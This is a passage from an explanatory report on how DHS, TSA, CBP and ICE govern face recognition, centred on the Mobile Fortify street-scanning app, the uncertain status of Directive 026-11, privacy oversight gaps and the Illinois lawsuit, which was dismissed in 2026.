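TSA and DHS officials told Nextgov in January 2024 that the checkpoint machines do not automatically store data and that TSA deletes photos after a match. TSA can, however, change the settings to record data for testing. In November 2024, a bipartisan group of senators asked the DHS inspector general to examine how TSA handles travelers' biometric data. The inspector general had begun an audit by early February 2025 (Bielby, 2025, *US Inspector General to audit TSA’s use of facial recognition technology*).

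The inspector general published a summary in September 2026 and classified the detailed findings. The auditors found a "significant weakness" in how the system protects passengers' privacy, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* (Cope and Ladun 2026), written for EFF. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery 2026) reports that a vendor of the checkpoint equipment could access and extract images of travelers' passports and driver's licenses without TSA's knowledge. This doesn't show that the vendor took any images, but TSA's statement that it deletes photos is much less reassuring if a contractor can copy identity documents without the agency noticing.

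DHS had good reason to watch for vendors copying travelers' data. During an earlier CBP face recognition pilot, the subcontractor Perceptics copied traveler images to its own network. A breach then compromised about 184,000 of them, and at least 19 ended up on the dark web. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) blamed CBP's inadequate security practices, and CBP agreed with all three of its recommendations. The directive later required every component to secure its face recognition systems, but three years after DHS adopted it, TSA still could not reliably tell whether a vendor was copying passengers' documents.

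## Is the face recognition directive still in force, and what does street scanning show?

In January 2025, DHS published the test results that Directive 026-11 required. A month later it removed the directive's text from its website. DHS did not tell PCLOB's staff whether the directive still applied or whether it planned a replacement, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. In their May 2025 report, the staff recommended that DHS restore the directive and publicly affirm it as controlling policy, or issue an equivalent.

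Later that year, DHS officials attributed the removal to routine website maintenance, and a spokesperson said that such removals "do not represent a change in policy". But Illinois and Chicago allege in a January 2026 lawsuit against DHS that the department rescinded the directive on or before February 14, 2025, as Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reports.

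"On or before" gives only the latest possible date, so the plaintiffs may have inferred the rescission from the missing web page rather than from an order. Taking a document off a website does not cancel it, and the spokesperson's statement implies that the directive was not rescinded. It is probably still formally in force, but the spokesperson did not say that ICE agents must follow it now. Archived copies show what the rules were, but not whether they still apply to agents.

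Even if DHS did rescind the directive, agents may not be free to act on a face recognition match alone. Directive 139-08, as DHS issued it in January 2025, also bans relying on AI output as the sole basis for enforcement, although Wilkinson reported that the chief AI officer can now waive its prohibitions. Its protection against mass monitoring is weaker than the face recognition directive's ban, because it prohibits only unlawful or improper surveillance.

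### What Mobile Fortify does

The uncertainty matters most for Mobile Fortify, a phone app developed by CBP that immigration agents use to scan people they meet. An agent captures a face or fingerprints with the phone's camera, and the app searches government records for the person's identity and immigration status.

Much of what outsiders know comes from a May 2025 privacy threshold analysis, which the news site 404 Media obtained. DHS privacy staff use this short form to decide whether a project needs a full privacy impact assessment. According to the analysis, the app is meant to identify people the government can deport. But agents may use it on anyone they encounter and on that person's associates, "regardless of citizenship or immigration status", because agents do not know at first who is a citizen. People cannot decline, and DHS keeps their photos and fingerprints for 15 years, even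 if they are US citizens.

404 Media, citing the same document, reported that the app draws on more than 200 million images. Bloomberg later found a figure of 1.2 billion in federal records. Both figures may be right, because a search doesn't have to cover every image in the databases behind the app.

Other details are allegations. Illinois and Chicago say DHS launched the app around June 2025 and had used it in the field more than 100,000 times by January 2026, which would be roughly 450 to 500 scans a day. They also say it searches CBP's Traveler Verification Service, Border Patrol systems and the department's main biometric database. Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee say in a fact sheet that ICE sent the app into the field while it was still in beta testing.

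DHS's own disclosures support the concern about haste. After the app went into use, the department's AI inventory still listed the app's impact assessment, independent review, ongoing monitoring, fail-safe procedures and appeal process as in progress, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

The privacy documentation is also thin. According to the threshold analysis, the app required a privacy impact assessment, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that existing documents covered it. One was a 2019 assessment of an ICE enforcement database, which dealt with biometrics from people under investigation or subject to removal. Agents may scan passersby who are neither, and the 2019 assessment does not examine the risks to them of DHS keeping their photos for 15 years.

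### The directive's rules applied to one scan

According to the Illinois complaint, masked federal agents stopped two teenagers on bicycles near a high school in autumn 2025 and demanded proof of citizenship. One teenager said he was 16 and a US citizen, but he did not have his school ID with him. An agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?" The colleague pointed a phone at the boy and appeared to photograph his face.

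If this happened as alleged and the directive was in force, the first question is whether the chief information officer had approved the app after the usual privacy and civil rights review. The decision by the CBP and ICE privacy officers does not show such approval, though the chief information officer may still have approved the app, perhaps through the 30-day emergency route. But the inventory does show that agents were scanning people before DHS had finished checking the tool.

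The directive barred DHS from collecting face data solely because of protected traits such as age or ethnicity. If the agents scanned the boy only because of his apparent ethnicity, they broke this rule, but the account of the stop does not establish why they chose him.

Evidence from California suggests that a written rule may not be enough. Matthews (2026) reported in *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* that in October 2026 a federal judge barred agents in and around Los Angeles from stopping people merely because they look Latino. The government had shown that it trains agents to follow the law, but the judge found a "mountain of evidence" that in practice they do not. Her order concerns stops, not face scans, though a street scan usually begins with a stop. The order is preliminary, and the administration has appealed.

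The boy could not refuse the scan, but that did not necessarily breach the directive, which gave citizens the right to opt out only when face recognition was used for purposes other than law enforcement. CBP's program for travelers lets citizens decline, and if they consent, it keeps their photos only until it has verified their identity. Mobile Fortify uses the same matching service but offers neither protection.

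The directive required human examiners to review any match the app returned before anyone acted on it. An agent glancing at a phone during a stop is a poor substitute for a trained examiner, particularly if the agent already suspects the person.

An agent who arrested someone on a match alone would clearly break the sole-basis rule. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, said ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive determination" of a person's status, even if a birth certificate contradicted it. This is Thompson's account, not a published ICE policy.

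In most stops an agent could cite other evidence, such as a missing ID or an evasive answer, and say that the match was not the sole basis. The rule does not specify how much other evidence an agent needs, or what to do if that evidence contradicts the match. But if a match outweighs even a birth certificate, no other evidence can change the result, and the agent would in practice be relying on the match alone.

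A match can at best establish who someone is, not their status. For that, the agent depends on government records, which may be out of date if the person has since become a citizen. The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, because a citizen who has never traveled abroad may not be in the databases.

If the agents let the boy go, they may not have done anything the sole-basis rule covers. DHS could still keep his photo until he was 31. That would not obviously break the rules either, because the directive set no shorter retention period for children and did not require a parent's consent.

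### Many scans together

Neither a single stop nor the number of scans settles whether the scanning amounts to the "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring" that the directive banned. Airports scan far more than 500 faces a day, and a defender of the app could argue that each scan identifies one person during one encounter, which is different from following people around.

The case that street scanning breaches the ban is that the privacy analysis lets agents scan people without first suspecting them of anything, and that DHS stores the results for years. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, write that the app was integral to an enforcement campaign in Minnesota early in 2026, which the city of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests. It would be fair to call the scanning there "indiscriminate" if agents scanned whomever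 they met, but not if they scanned only people they already had reason to stop. The total number of scans can't show which they did, so DHS would have to publish the reasons for the scans.

DHS personnel have also pulled images while detaining American protesters, according to the records that Bloomberg reviewed. Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026) reports that three people who had observed immigration enforcement sued DHS in July 2026, alleging that it illegally recorded them and revoked their trusted traveler status. If DHS did this only because they were watching agents, it would violate the directive's ban on targeting people solely for exercising constitutional rights.

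### Objections from outside groups and Congress

Twenty-five organizations, including the ACLU and EPIC (2025), wrote to Roman Jankowski, the department's chief privacy officer, on November 25, 2025. They asked ICE to immediately stop using face recognition in the field. They also asked the Privacy Office to release its analyses of the app and to say whether Directive 026-11 was still DHS policy and, if not, to provide the policy that had replaced it.

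The groups argued that face recognition makes more errors with women and people of color, and with the poor photos agents are likely to take on the street. They knew of no other US law enforcement agency whose policy lets officers treat a match as definitive. CBP and TSA both check identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

One of their examples is less persuasive. They cited a US citizen whom ICE wrongly considered deportable "based on biometric confirmation of his identity". The news report of that case dates from April 2025, before the app's reported launch. The case shows that officials can trust biometrics too much, but not that Mobile Fortify makes errors.

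The groups also said that the app would be just as disturbing if it were 100 percent accurate. It reportedly offers a "Super Query" that connects a face to records on vehicles, addresses, phone numbers and firearms. Testing, the directive's main safeguard, addresses only part of the problem, because a more accurate app would lead to fewer wrongful arrests but would also be better at identifying people at a protest.

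In Congress, nine Senate Democrats wrote to ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, in September 2025 and asked him to suspend the app until a full privacy review. In January 2026, Thompson drew up a House bill, the *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act* (2026). It would give the Secretary 30 days to write standards that:

- limit Mobile Fortify and similar named apps to identifying people at ports of entry;
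- stop DHS from sharing the apps with other federal, state or local agencies;
- require DHS to remove the apps from its own devices elsewhere and disable copies on other devices;
- require DHS to destroy citizens' images and fingerprints, immediately for those it already holds and within 12 hours for new ones at ports of entry.

The bill would stop the street scans, and a later Secretary could not undo it by taking down a web page. But its deletion rules protect only citizens, so DHS could keep a permanent resident's photo. It also covers only these apps and their successors, so it would not affect ICE's contract with Clearview AI, reportedly worth a total of $9.2 million. A law containing the sole-basis rule would cover any face recognition product, but agents could still scan people.

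### A similar app for local police

*DHS document shares plan to give local police departments facial recognition tech* (Anderson and Martínez, June 2026) reports on a plan to extend face scanning beyond federal agents. A ten-page DHS privacy threshold analysis from September 2025 describes an app called the ICE Task Force Module, for state and local officers whom ICE has deputized under section 287(g) of immigration law. The app could reach more than 1,000 agencies.

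An officer would photograph someone, and the app would compare the face with more than 250 million DHS and visa records. According to Biometric Update, the officer would then receive a text message with either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person under ICE's authority, or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. DHS would keep every new photo and its location for 15 years, whether or not the photo matched a record. The person photographed would receive no privacy notice.

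ICE's Privacy Office called the app "privacy sensitive" but again judged the existing paperwork sufficient for up to three years. The form gives a launch date of September 24, 2025, one day before the office approved it, but also describes the app as still in development. Biometric Update believes the app is Mobile Fortify under another name. It is unclear how the app relates to Mobile Identify, a different app that CBP offered to local police until December 2025. The form is good evidence of what ICE planned, but not of how many officers use such an app now.

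The text message would make the directive's human review harder, because an officer who receives only a code has no candidate photo to compare with the person stopped. Someone at ICE would have to examine the match before the officer acted on it, and the person would presumably have to wait. It is also unclear how the directive, an internal DHS rule, would bind a sheriff's deputy, although deputized officers work under ICE's supervision.

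### The department's defense and the court ruling

DHS has publicly defended its authority more than the app. Bloomberg Law's *Illinois, Chicago Sue Over ‘Menacing’ Immigration Tactics* reported that spokesperson Tricia McLaughlin called the lawsuit "baseless" and said that enforcing federal law is "a clear federal responsibility" under the Constitution. Her response addresses the claim that federal agents had no right to operate in Chicago, but not whether they followed the department's own rules on face recognition.

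The practical case for such an app is reasonable. Agents have to find out whom they are dealing with, and a fast, accurate check could free a citizen who would otherwise wait in custody. Some officers using the local police version would even get an instruction not to make an arrest. Judging whether this works would require DHS to publish how often agents wrongly detain people when they use the app and when they don't.

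In the *Joint Initial Status Report* (2026), which both sides filed in February, the government argued that states cannot sue over federal immigration enforcement of this kind, that the plaintiffs had not identified any "final agency action" for a court to review, and that Congress had limited the courts' power to intervene. None of these arguments depends on whether the app is accurate or the directive still applies. The plaintiffs planned to request internal memos and emails, which might have shown what happened to the directive. The government wanted disclosure to wait until the judge had ruled on its motion to dismiss.

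Judge Sara Ellis heard oral argument in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*, and dismissed the case on November 30, 2026. *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026), citing the Chicago Sun-Times, reports that she found the state and city lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. They had sued four months after the enforcement campaign began, when many agents had already left Illinois, so she considered future misconduct speculative. Ellis added that she "does not condone" the administration's actions. The dismissal did not decide whether the scans were lawful or whether DHS rescinded the directive.

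The plaintiffs have until February 1, 2027, to file again. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) ran to 103 pages, about seven of them on biometric scanning. Ellis advised them to challenge only the policies that directly affect the state's or the city's own interests, and to show that agents are still enforcing those policies when they file. To challenge Mobile Fortify, they would therefore need evidence that agents are still using it to scan people in Illinois. A resident whose photo DHS has kept might find it easier to show a continuing injury.
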